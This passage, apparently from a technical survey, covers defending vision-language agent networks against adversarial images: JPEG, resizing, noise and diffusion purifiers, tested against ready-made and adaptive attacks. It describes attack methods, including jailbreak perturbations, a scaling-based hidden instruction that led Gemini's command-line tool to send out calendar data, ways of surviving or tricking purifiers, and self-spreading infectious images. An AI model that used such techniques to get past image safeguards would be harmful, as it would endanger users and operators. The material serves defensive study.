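Added noise changes each pixel by a random amount. The noise has to be fairly strong to disrupt an attack, because a model combines information from many pixels and small random changes tend to cancel out. Noise also builds up if agents store the purified copy. If each hop typically changes a pixel by 5 levels, the total change after five hops is typically about 11 levels, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of hops.

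Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a smaller number of levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are 17 apart. A change of 8 then disappears in about half of the pixels and becomes a change of 17 in the rest, so on average the perturbation is as strong as before. It disappears reliably only in flat areas whose colour lies near one of the 16 levels. Using fewer levels removes more of the perturbation but breaks smooth areas such as skies into visible bands.

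### Tests on vision-language models

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, tested most of these transforms on Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023. Their attack adds a perturbation that draws the model's attention away from the start of its prompt, where safety instructions and role markers appear. A single image is meant to make the model comply with many harmful requests. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and compared their attack with an older one that optimizes only the model's output.

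| Transform | New attack succeeds | Older attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 61% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% | 5% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Resize to 0.9 and back | 10% | 7% |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 7% | 9% |
| Blur, 3 by 3 pixels | 9% | 8% |
| Blur, 5 by 5 pixels | 3% | 2% |
| Noise, about 3 levels | 91% | 66% |
| Noise, about 5 levels | 91% | 67% |
| Noise, about 13 levels | 19% | 5% |
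| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 85% | 6% |
| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 16% | 6% |

The result for JPEG at quality 90 overstates the protection that compression offers. The quantization steps for brightness at that setting range only from 2 to 24, too small to erase a perturbation with the study's default budget of 16/255. Much of the perturbation must therefore have remained in the image when the attack failed. The attack was not built to survive transforms, and it apparently needed more exact pixel values than JPEG preserved. An attacker who accounts for compression during optimization could exploit what remains. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, reports that doing so raised an attack's success rate against robot-control models from 2% to 28.7% at JPEG quality 50.

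The contrast between JPEG and light noise has a precedent in the first study of JPEG as a defence, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016). The researchers attacked an image classifier by shifting every colour value by a fixed amount in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. A shift of one level lowered the average probability of the classifier's original answer from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and JPEG at quality 75 raised it to just over 0.4. Compression made almost no difference for shifts of 5 and 10 levels.

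Dziugaite and colleagues then recorded how JPEG had changed each pixel, shuffled those changes randomly across the picture and added them to the adversarial image. The image remained adversarial, even though the changes were the same sizes as before. JPEG therefore worked because of where and in which direction it changed the pixels, not only how much. Light noise resembles the shuffled changes, which is probably why it had so little effect on Qwen-VL.

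*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes a tougher attack, which makes a model answer a different question from the one the user asked. The attackers optimized it to withstand scaling, rotation, brightness changes, blur and noise, but not JPEG compression. Without a defence, it nearly always worked on the version of MiniGPT-4 they had optimized it for. The table shows how often it still worked on that model after three transforms, for three collections of pictures.

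| Transform | MSCOCO (everyday scenes) | ImageNet (single objects) | TextVQA (pictures with text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| Random resizing with padding | 14% | 31% | 33% |
| Small random rotation | 23% | 33% | 31% |

JPEG let the fewest attacks through, and it was the only one of these transforms with no similar transform in the attackers' optimization. It stopped most attempts even though the attackers had penalized fine detail in the perturbation, which should have helped it survive compression. They had added that penalty to make the perturbation less visible and less specific to one model.

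Survival rates of 13% to 21% would miss the 90% blocking target for ten-picture albums, while the 6% on Qwen-VL would meet it. This comparison is uncertain because both studies measured what the model wrote, which corresponds to the symptom rate. The transmission rate could stay higher, since retrieval requires less precision.

The Qwen-VL percentages are also shares of requests, all made with the same attack image. The 6% therefore doesn't mean that 6 in 100 attack images survive, and a different image could succeed on many more requests.

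### Instructions written in plain letters

Purification is meant to keep an image's visible content, so it should not be expected to remove instructions that people can read. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added a line of text to the top of document images, instructing the model to begin its reply with a particular software command. They refined the wording against each model, then tested the finished images with simple defences.

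| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| JPEG at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the size, then restore it | 4% | 25% | 57% |

The transforms helped by making the letters harder to read, and they would do the same to the rest of the document. The attackers did not adapt to the defences, and larger or bolder letters might have restored some of the attacks' lost success. The commands also had to be exact, including every argument, so one blurred letter could make an attack fail. These models are the most recent in any of the tests described here, but the attacks used readable text, so the results are only weak evidence of how the same models respond to purified pixel perturbations.

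### Compression before and after the attack

The order of attack and compression matters too. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that alter pictures before compression with attacks that alter them afterwards. A standard classifier correctly labelled 79% of clean pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. A one-step attack like the one in the 2016 study reduced this to 23%, and compressing the attacked pictures raised it to 46%. When the pictures were compressed first and then attacked, accuracy fell to 8%.

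The proposed explanation is that compression removes some of the detail a classifier uses to recognize the correct category, so a smaller change is enough to make it choose another one. To check this, Evans and colleagues took 100 correctly classified pictures and examined thousands of slightly altered versions of each. The classifier labeled a smaller share of these versions correctly as JPEG quality decreased. Compression after an attack can help, though, because it removes part of the adversarial change.

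The recovery from 23% to 46% agrees with the earlier work on JPEG, but the amplifying effect may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Elsewhere the paper reports 10% accuracy under the plain attack and the same 8% under the attack on compressed pictures. In a comparison at equal budgets, compressing first lowered accuracy by about 1 to 4 more percentage points with this attack. The gap was 7 to 9 points for classifiers trained to resist adversarial images.

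All of these experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show that compression makes vision-language models easier to attack. The same mechanism could affect those models, since compression also removes detail from the pictures they receive, but making a model write a chosen sentence is a different task from pushing a picture into a neighbouring category. It is safer to assume that the order of compression and attack matters for these models too. If an attacker alters a picture after the sender has compressed it, the compression gives no protection and may help the attacker slightly. This is another reason to purify pictures at the receiver, even if they have already been through JPEG many times.

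Purifying images with simple transforms is an idea about a decade old. Evans and colleagues list 2018 work by Guo and others among the studies that followed the first JPEG experiments, and they include reduced bit depth among the transforms tried. They note that later evaluations found ways around many of these defences. The early studies still help explain how the transforms work, but they measured success rates against weaker attacks on older classifiers.

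### When shrinking a picture reveals an instruction

Resizing can also activate an attack. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once software shrinks them. The security company used one to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker. The tool's settings let it do this without asking the user. The attack also worked on several other products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant.

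The trick relies on some pixels counting far more than others when an image is resized. In bicubic resizing, a common method, each new pixel is a weighted sum of 16 old ones. The attacker picks a picture with a large dark area and brightens mainly the pixels with high weights. At full size the area still looks dark, but in the small version the background turns red and black letters stand out against it. The changes have to suit the resizing software, so the company first sent test patterns through each product to identify its method.

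Trail of Bits advises against relying on a resizing method that seems harder to exploit. It recommends limiting upload dimensions instead of shrinking pictures. Where shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing the user exactly what the model will receive. Between agents there is usually no user to look at a preview. The equivalent is to run any check for hidden text or harmful content after the final resize, because a check on the original would miss the instruction.

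In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much shrinking this type of attack needs. They used an image generator to hide instructions in textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. An image succeeded if a model could read the instruction in a smaller version but not at 512 by 512 pixels. Averaged over four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 59% at 64 by 64 pixels, 18% at 128, 7% at 224 and 6% at 336. Moderate resizing is therefore much safer than making thumbnails, at least against images designed for extreme shrinking. Reading the instruction also rarely led to obeying it. When two of the models operated web pages, they took an action related to the attack in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% at baseline.

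Other simple transforms gave no protection. In a separate test with an open model, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 67% to 69% succeeded after blurring, median filtering, JPEG compression at quality 75 or a different resizing method. The instruction is part of the picture's coarse structure, which these transforms all preserve.

Zhao and colleagues got better results with a detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. On 70 attack images, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 24%, and it rejected none of 70 matched clean pictures. After the attackers had one round of training against it, it still reduced the rate from 43% to 15%. But it has to examine ten versions of every picture,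 and 70 clean pictures are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

The operator of an agent network can narrow the search because they know which input sizes the models use. LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, Qwen-VL takes 448 by 448 and MiniGPT-4 takes 224 by 224. A picture that the purifier has saved and checked at 448 pixels can still reveal an instruction when an agent running MiniGPT-4 shrinks it to 224. The purifier therefore has to check each picture at every input size in the network, using the same resizing software as each agent.

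## Purification with diffusion models

JPEG compression removes the same kinds of detail from every image, so an attacker can put a perturbation in the detail it keeps. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the whole image, then uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to reconstruct a clean image from the noisy one. It doesn't discard a fixed set of patterns, and it stops some perturbations that survive compression. But even fast versions take about a second per image, and the model can get small details such as letters wrong.

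### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model generates images. Its developers add random noise to ordinary pictures and train a neural network to estimate the noise in each one. To create a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. A purifier adds some noise to the incoming picture, then runs only the last part of this process on it.

First, the purifier mixes the incoming image x with noise:

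x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise, with one random number per colour value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. As the noise level t rises from 0 to 1, α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0, so x(0) is the original image and x(1) is almost pure noise. The purifier adds noise up to a chosen level, and the network then removes the noise step by step.

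A defender mainly has to decide how much noise to add. There must be enough to stop the perturbation from working, but too much also hides the image's content, and the network then fills in plausible but invented details, for example turning small print into shapes that only resemble letters.

### What the noise hides and what it leaves

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes every value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031, and the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the change at any single pixel is only about a fifth of the typical noise, so the noise hides it.

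The pattern as a whole is still detectable under the noise. Someone who had the clean image and the perturbation could subtract the clean image from the noisy one, multiply each remaining value by +1 or −1 to match the sign of the attacker's change, and add up the results. The attacker's changes would contribute about 4,700 to this sum. The noise values would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 58, which is about 80 times smaller.

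The Kullback–Leibler divergence expresses the same thing in units called nats. It measures how easy it is to tell which of two sources a noisy image came from. For two images that differ by δ, under noise with standard deviation σ, it is

D = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²) = 150,528 × (8/255)² / (2 × 0.15²) ≈ 3,300 nats,

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. A value near zero would mean that the noise had erased the difference. Reaching even half a nat would take noise with a standard deviation of about 12, twelve times the full range from black to white.

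Papers on diffusion purification usually give the noise level t instead of a standard deviation. The table gives the standard deviation for several values of t under a common schedule, α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), with the noise rescaled to match pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise level t | Standard deviation of noise | Divergence in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.07 | 14,700 |
| 0.075 | 0.13 | 4,500 |
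| 0.1 | 0.17 | 2,600 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 570 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 72 |

Noise alone doesn't erase the adversarial pattern at any practical level, so the result depends on the denoising network. The network tends to remove fine, irregular changes along with the noise, because ordinary photographs rarely contain them. It may keep a smooth change in brightness, because that could be a shadow. The purifier doesn't have to remove every trace, because many attacks fail when their pattern is partly damaged.

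### DiffPure, the first version

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They proved that the divergence between the populations of clean and attacked images shrinks steadily as the noise grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how small it becomes at a usable noise level. A second theorem limits the distance between the purified image and the clean one to the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise level. This limit is never smaller than the original perturbation, so it can't establish that purification brings an image closer to the clean version, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

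Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on image classifiers, against attackers who knew about the purifier and calculated how each pixel affected the output through all the denoising steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one classifier correctly labelled 89% of clean pictures and 71% of attacked ones, with a budget of 8/255 and a noise level of 0.1. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, another classifier correctly labelled 68% of clean pictures and 41% of attacked ones, with a budget of 4/255 and a noise level of 0.15. The best earlier defence for that classifier, which trained it on attacked images, reached 38% on attacked pictures. Later evaluations with stronger adaptive attacks found diffusion purifiers less robust than previously reported.

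Much of the protection came from randomness in the denoising. When the researchers replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 71% to 40%, although accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly. They also reported that purification was too slow for real-time use, and that the method can't defend against colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

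The best noise level varied with the type of attack, from 0.075 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10. A defender who has to choose one level in advance will therefore add too much noise to some pictures and too little to others.

### DiffCAP's stopping rule

In *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the noise level separately for each image. The article came out under the same title in June 2026. Their method, DiffCAP, purifies an image in four steps.

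1. Compute the picture's features, the list of numbers that a CLIP image encoder produces for it.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 and compute the features again.
3. Compare the new features with the previous ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If the result is below 0.96, go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop adding noise and let the diffusion model remove it.

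The rule assumes that an attacked picture's features shift quickly at first, as the noise disrupts the perturbation, and then settle. To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable. The average score at that point was about 0.96. The same procedure gave 0.95 for colour photographs and 0.97 for line drawings, and performance changed little within that range.

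Stable features show only that a little more noise makes little difference, so the perturbation may still be there, particularly if it is strong. For perturbation budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum noise level of 0.04 to make sure the purifier removed enough of the perturbation. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget would have to apply that minimum to every image.

### What the recovery guarantee covers

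The paper also proves a guarantee for classifiers. Suppose that a classifier gives the noisy clean picture its correct label with probability at least p₁, and any other label with probability at most p₂. The correct label is then also the most likely one for the noisy attacked picture, provided that the noise satisfies

σ > 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the denominator is about 4.65. For a change of 2/255 in every value of a 224-by-224 image, ‖δ‖ is about 3.0, so σ has to exceed 1.3. A σ of 1.3 is more than the full range from black to white and corresponds to a noise level of about 0.45. DiffCAP typically stops at a noise level well below 0.075, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method as Fu and colleagues used it, even at the smallest perturbation budget they tested.

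The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. The probabilities p₁ and p₂ have to hold at every noise level up to 1, where the picture makes up less than 1% of the mixture. Multiplying all pixel values by a constant must not change the label. The result concerns the label of the noisy image, before the diffusion model has rebuilt it. The paper informally extends the argument to captions and answers, on the grounds that a model's text depends on its image features. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that noise helps, but a defender can't use it to certify a purifier.

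### Results by task and budget

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on LLaVA-1.5, on OpenFlamingo (another open vision-language model, with 9 billion parameters) and on CLIP used as a classifier. In the main tests, the attackers tried to cause any wrong caption, answer or label. They could compute gradients through the model but did not know about the purifier. The table gives results for a budget of 4/255. Caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other figures are the percentages of answers or labels that were correct.

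| Task and model | Clean, no purifier | Clean, DiffCAP | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, trained JPEG filter | Attacked, DiffPure | Attacked, DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO), LLaVA | 115.5 | 120.4 | 3.1 | 77.2 | 105.0 | 116.9 |
| Captions (COCO), OpenFlamingo | 79.7 | 81.4 | 1.1 | 43.9 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| General questions (VQAv2), LLaVA | 74.5 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
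| Questions about text (TextVQA), LLaVA | 37.1 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 28.9 |
| Classification (ImageNet-R), CLIP | 87.9 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |

DiffCAP restored most of the performance lost to the attacks, and its advantage over JPEG grew with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 16/255, LLaVA's caption score was 5 with the JPEG filter, 100 with DiffPure and 110 with DiffCAP.

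On clean pictures, the purifier did not worsen captions of everyday scenes, but it reduced LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text by almost a quarter. This loss matters for agents that exchange screenshots or documents. DiffPure did worse, scoring 20.9% on the same pictures, because it added more noise than most of them needed.

The researchers also tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 images per dataset. LLaVA's caption score fell from 122 on purified clean images to 115, and its accuracy on text questions fell from 25% to 22%. The attackers calculated their pixel changes as if the purifier left the image unaltered, which may have weakened the attack.

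An infectious image has to produce a particular output, so the closest test in the paper is the one with attacks that aim for a chosen caption. Fu and colleagues ran these attacks on MiniGPT-4 with 13 billion parameters and measured how similar the model's answers were to the chosen captions. Without a purifier, the similarity was 0.73 for one attack and 0.76 for a stronger one. With DiffCAP, it fell to 0.47 and 0.44, close to the 0.42 for clean images.

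DiffCAP also includes a jailbreak test on the same model, using 40 harmful requests and an existing attack with a budget of 16/255. The model gave 16 harmful answers with a clean picture, 24 with the attacked picture and 14 after purification. For requests about crime, the counts were 6, 12 and 5 out of 13. Purification removed the attack's effect but did not make the model safe, since the model answered many of these requests even with a clean picture. The test is weak evidence about a determined attacker because it used only 40 requests and the attack was not adapted to the purifier.

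DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure. Nearly all of DiffCAP's time went into denoising. Each feature check took a few milliseconds, so stopping early saved more time than the checks added.

### CoDefend, a denoiser trained on attacks

DiffPure and DiffCAP use diffusion models trained only on ordinary images. *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one on pairs of attacked and clean images. It starts from InstructPix2Pix, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that edits an image according to a written instruction, and uses the instruction to remove the adversarial noise and keep the original details. During training, the model receives the attacked image and a copy of the clean image with noise added, and it learns to estimate the added noise. To purify an attacked image, it generates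 a new image from noise, using the attacked one as a guide.

To see whether a denoiser trained on one attack also works against others, the team trained one on BARD and tested it on BARD and three other attacks. BARD and TRANSFER are designed to produce a chosen output, while VLATTACK and BSA are designed to produce any wrong output. The table shows how often the models correctly answered questions about the attacked images.

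| Attack | Model | No purifier | DiffPure | CoDefend's denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARD (used in training) | BLIP-2 | 23% | 53% | 64% |
| BARD (used in training) | MiniGPT-4 | 34% | 72% | 72% |
| TRANSFER | BLIP | 54% | 75% | 89% |
| TRANSFER | BLIP-2 | 37% | 36% | 39% |
| TRANSFER | MiniGPT-4 | 67% | 77% | 75% |
| VLATTACK | BLIP | 50% | 45% | 59% |
| BSA | BLIP | 62% | 50% | 64% |

In captioning, the two targeted attacks succeeded on 77% to 100% of pictures without purification, and on none with either CoDefend's denoiser or DiffPure. The reported percentages imply about 120 to 150 pictures per test, so a true success rate of 2% or 3% could have gone unnoticed. Since both purifiers reached zero, training CoDefend's denoiser on attacks brought no visible gain in blocking these targeted outputs, but it did bring a gain in picture quality. On clean pictures, a measure of how well captions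 matched the image fell by 4% to 6% with CoDefend's denoiser and by 10% to 17% with DiffPure.

CoDefend also uses a language model to write a protective phrase that goes before the user's question. On attacks outside the training data, the phrase sometimes lowered accuracy. With BLIP under the TRANSFER attack, for example, accuracy fell from 89% to 83%. The phrase also could not affect transmission in *Agent Smith*, because retrieval comes before the question.

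None of the four attacks was designed to account for the purifier. A denoiser trained on known attacks may also do worse on a perturbation built quite differently, and the test with three further attacks only partly addresses that.

### MANI-Pure and the frequencies of an attack

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, start from the observation that common attacks put most of their changes into fine detail. Equal noise everywhere then damages the coarse structure of a picture for little benefit. Their purifier splits the picture into waves of different widths with a Fourier transform and groups them into frequency bands. Each band gets a weight of

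w = 1 / (M^γ + c),

where M is the band's average strength in the picture, γ controls how sharply the weights differ and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weak bands, which usually contain fine detail, therefore get large weights. The purifier converts the weights into a map with one value per pixel and multiplies the noise by that map.

This last step may not work as intended. Multiplying independent noise by a fixed map changes where in the picture the noise is strong, but its average strength stays the same at every frequency. That could explain why the weighting contributed little. On CIFAR-10, adding it to DiffPure raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 85.6% to 86.3%. A second component, introduced by an earlier purifier called FreqPure, copies the strength of the coarse waves from the incoming picture at each denoising step and keeps their positions close to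 the original. It raised accuracy to 90.2% by itself, and the two together reached 91.0%.

Huang and colleagues tested only classification, mostly with CLIP, but their attackers knew about the purifier and averaged their calculations over its random noise. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, CLIP correctly labelled 73.1% of clean pictures and 68.9% of attacked ones when using their purifier, compared with 71.1% and 42.9% when using DiffPure. A purifier based on a different diffusion model, without the frequency weighting, reached 68.1% on attacked pictures.

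Because the design preserves coarse structure, it could also preserve the smooth perturbations that survive JPEG compression and resizing, which is a weakness in agent networks. The paper reports no captioning, jailbreak or agent tests.

### A test in front of a shopping agent

Vision-language agents often work with large pages where one small element determines what they do. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several diffusion purifiers under these conditions in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They found that earlier pixel-level evaluations on agents had covered JPEG, blur and noise but no diffusion purifier.

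Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose a requested product from five on a web page of 960 by 540 pixels. The attacker perturbed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but left the products recognizable to people. The attacker knew the model but not the purifier, and designed some perturbations to withstand JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. For each defence, the table shows the accuracy lost on clean pages and how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages, each carrying the perturbation that worked best against that defence.

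| Defence | Noise level | Points lost on clean pages | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | None | 3.0 | 40% |
| DiffCAP | Set by its stopping rule | 1.0 | 30% |
| SSNI | Estimated from the picture | 2.5 | 57% |
| Fixed noise | 0.048 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Fixed noise | 0.175 | 2.5 | 75% |
| Fixed noise | 0.2 | 4.0 | 85% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 0.4 in a selected region, 0.2 elsewhere | 3.0 | 88% |

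The amount of noise explains most of these differences. A change of 64/255 is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. At DiffCAP's minimum level of 0.04, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07, too small to hide the perturbation even at a single pixel. At level 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.36. SSNI estimates a level for each picture, and its estimates averaged 0.048 for the attacked pages. They barely rose when the researchers added a smooth perturbation, because the estimator could not distinguish it from ordinary content. Divide-and-Conquer was about as accurate without its selected region.

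DiffCAP did better against changes of 8/255 in photographs containing text, raising accuracy from 23% to 61%, although Divide-and-Conquer reached 88%. Adding as little noise as possible, as DiffCAP does, therefore suits faint perturbations but fails against visible ones. An attacker doesn't need to keep an image inconspicuous if no person looks at the images agents exchange, so a fixed noise level near 0.2 is the safer starting point for an agent network.

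Even the successful purifiers left much of the attack in place. After Divide-and-Conquer, a median of 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy remained in the attacked photo, but the agent usually chose correctly. This fits the worked example, in which the noise weakens a pattern without erasing it.

Diffusion models also have a fixed working size, 256 by 256 pixels in these tests. Shrinking each picture to that size lowered accuracy on questions about text by 36 points. When Lin and colleagues instead divided the picture into overlapping tiles and purified each at full resolution with the same purifier, the drop was only 4 points. That figure comes from purifying each picture 20 times and taking the most common answer, which an agent that stores a single purified copy can't do. Using four denoising steps instead of 200 made almost no difference to accuracy and reduced the time for a web page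 from 46 seconds to about one second.

### Retrieval scores and networks of agents

There is no known test of diffusion purification inside a network of agents. Lin and colleagues studied one agent making one decision. Ma and colleagues mention diffusion purification as an existing defence for single models, but their network experiments compare only their own method, *Cowpox* and the undefended attack. Nobody appears to have measured how purification changes an infectious image's rank in an album, so its effect on the transmission rate is unknown.

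The closest evidence comes from classification tests with CLIP. A CLIP classifier compares one picture with many texts and chooses the best match, while the retrieval program in *Agent Smith* compares one text with many pictures, but both use the same kind of score. In Fu and colleagues' test on ImageNet-R, attacks that had changed every label changed few once DiffCAP had purified the pictures. Accuracy on these pictures was 6 points lower than on clean pictures that had also been purified. If retrieval behaved the same way, DiffCAP would meet the 90% blocking target for a ten-picture album. But the attackers did not know about the purifier, and their budget of 4/255 was half the smallest whole-image budget in Gu and colleagues' main results.

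Fu and colleagues also compared the CLIP features of purified pictures with those of the clean originals and found an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.93. Even a similarity of 0.93 allows a large change in rank, because two pictures that similar can differ by up to 0.37 in their score against the same text, and a picture and a fitting caption usually score only around 0.3. A defender therefore has to measure directly whether an infectious image still outranks the others in an album.

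An attacker might be able to make DiffCAP stop adding noise too early. DiffCAP stops once the image's features are stable, and an attacker can optimize an infectious image to keep its high CLIP score when noise is added, which might make its features stable from the start. Using a different encoder for the stopping rule than for retrieval would make this attack harder, and using a fixed noise level would prevent the early stop.

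Purification is also untested against border perturbations, which can change colours by far more than noise at these levels can hide. A purifier could crop off the border before adding noise, but an attacker who expected this could move the perturbation inwards.

The studies described here also purify only original images, so they do not show whether purifying an image repeatedly over several hops would destroy the perturbation or the useful content first.

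## Testing the purifier against attackers who know about it

Most of the studies above tested purifiers on attack images made without the purifier in mind. Those tests show how easily purification disables existing attack images, but a defender needs to know how hard it is to make one that survives purification. An attacker can search for such an image in private, so the defender has to run the same search first.

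### Why ready-made attacks overstate protection

In a ready-made attack, the attacker optimizes the image without the purifier. The image only has to work with its exact pixels, not on altered versions, so many such images fail after almost any disturbance. Li and colleagues' attack on Qwen-VL was probably of this kind, since even light JPEG compression stopped it.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The attacker includes the purifier in the optimization and chooses small pixel changes by their effect after purification. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw. This assumption suits agent networks because every agent that purifies its own images holds a copy of the purifier, so an attacker who compromises one such agent can obtain it.

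A purifier that fails against ready-made attacks is inadequate, but one that stops them may still fail against an attacker who designs images to defeat it.

### Random transforms and expectation over transformation

Some purifiers make random choices, such as a different scale factor for each image. The standard attack on them is expectation over transformation, which *ADBM* (2024), a study of diffusion purifiers, credits to 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues. They wanted to make objects that would fool an image classifier from many angles, and one result was a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier took for a rifle. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes

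E[S(T(x + δ))], with T drawn at random from P and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

x is the clean image and ε is the perturbation budget. P is the range of transforms the purifier might apply, and T is one of them. S measures how well the purified image serves the attacker, for instance by its CLIP score against typical plans. E is the average over random choices of T, which the attacker estimates from a sample of transforms. Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to conversations by optimizing an image over 512 recorded chats.

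The formula shows why secret randomness helps less than one might expect. Randomness protects only to the extent that the transforms differ in which perturbations they let through. Suppose a purifier secretly picks one of 200 scale factors for each image. Neighbouring factors change a picture in nearly the same way, so a coarse pattern that survives one of them will probably survive most of the others. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the factor, which would work only once in 200 attempts.

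An agent network also helps the attacker, because the image doesn't have to survive purification every time. With ten-picture albums, an image that agents pass on in 30% of chats still creates about three new carriers for each existing one.

Randomness increases the computation an attack needs and can force the attacker to use a larger, more visible perturbation. It can also make the purifier look more robust to a tester than it is. If the attack samples too few transforms, its estimate of the best direction to change each pixel is mostly noise, and the attack fails even though a working perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

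Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common this problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They re-examined nine recent defences meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on some form of masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The broken defences included a set of simple transforms, such as JPEG compression and reduced bit depth, and a method that randomly resized and padded each picture. Their developers had tested them only with attacks that the masking defeated. A modern purifier built from the same parts should therefore count as unproven until someone has seriously tried to break it.

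### The one test in an agent network

*Agent Smith* reports the only known test in which adaptive images had to spread between agents. The software randomly resized and flipped images and compressed half of them at JPEG quality 75, yet about 90% of agents showed symptoms.

Gu and colleagues got this result with larger perturbation budgets than in their main experiments. One image had a 16-pixel-wide border, which covers about 18% of a 336-by-336 picture. In the other, every colour value could change by up to 32/255, four times the smallest whole-image budget in the main results.

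Mild random transforms did not end the outbreak. At least 90% of the agents must have been carrying the image, which by the album formula c = 1 − (1 − βc)^10 requires a transmission rate β of at least 0.23. That is more than twice the threshold of 0.1 for a ten-picture album.

The test doesn't show how much the transforms weakened the attack. A β of 0.23 and a β of 1 both end with 90% or more of agents infected in the long run, so the final share hardly distinguishes a useless filter from one that blocks three quarters of transmissions. The published curves also cover only images prepared for the transforms. Without unprepared images for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the attack's survival came from the preparation and how much from the larger budgets.

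The transforms were also weak for a purifier, since each pass compressed only half of the images. A purifier that compressed every image at quality 50, or that used a diffusion model, might have done better. Gu and colleagues suggest diffusion purification as a defence worth trying, but they expect attackers to adapt to it too.

### The same attack before and after preparation

Two studies from 2026 tested the same attack with and without preparation for JPEG, which shows the effect of preparation. The first, *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026), attacked agents that shop online. The agent sees five products of the same kind and has to buy one. The attacker controls only one product's photo and can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The perturbation draws the model's attention to that photo, so that the agent buys the product wherever it appears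 on the page.

The table shows how often four open models chose the attacker's product. Chance is 20%.

| Model | Clean photo | Attack, no compression | Attack, JPEG quality 75 | Attack prepared for JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

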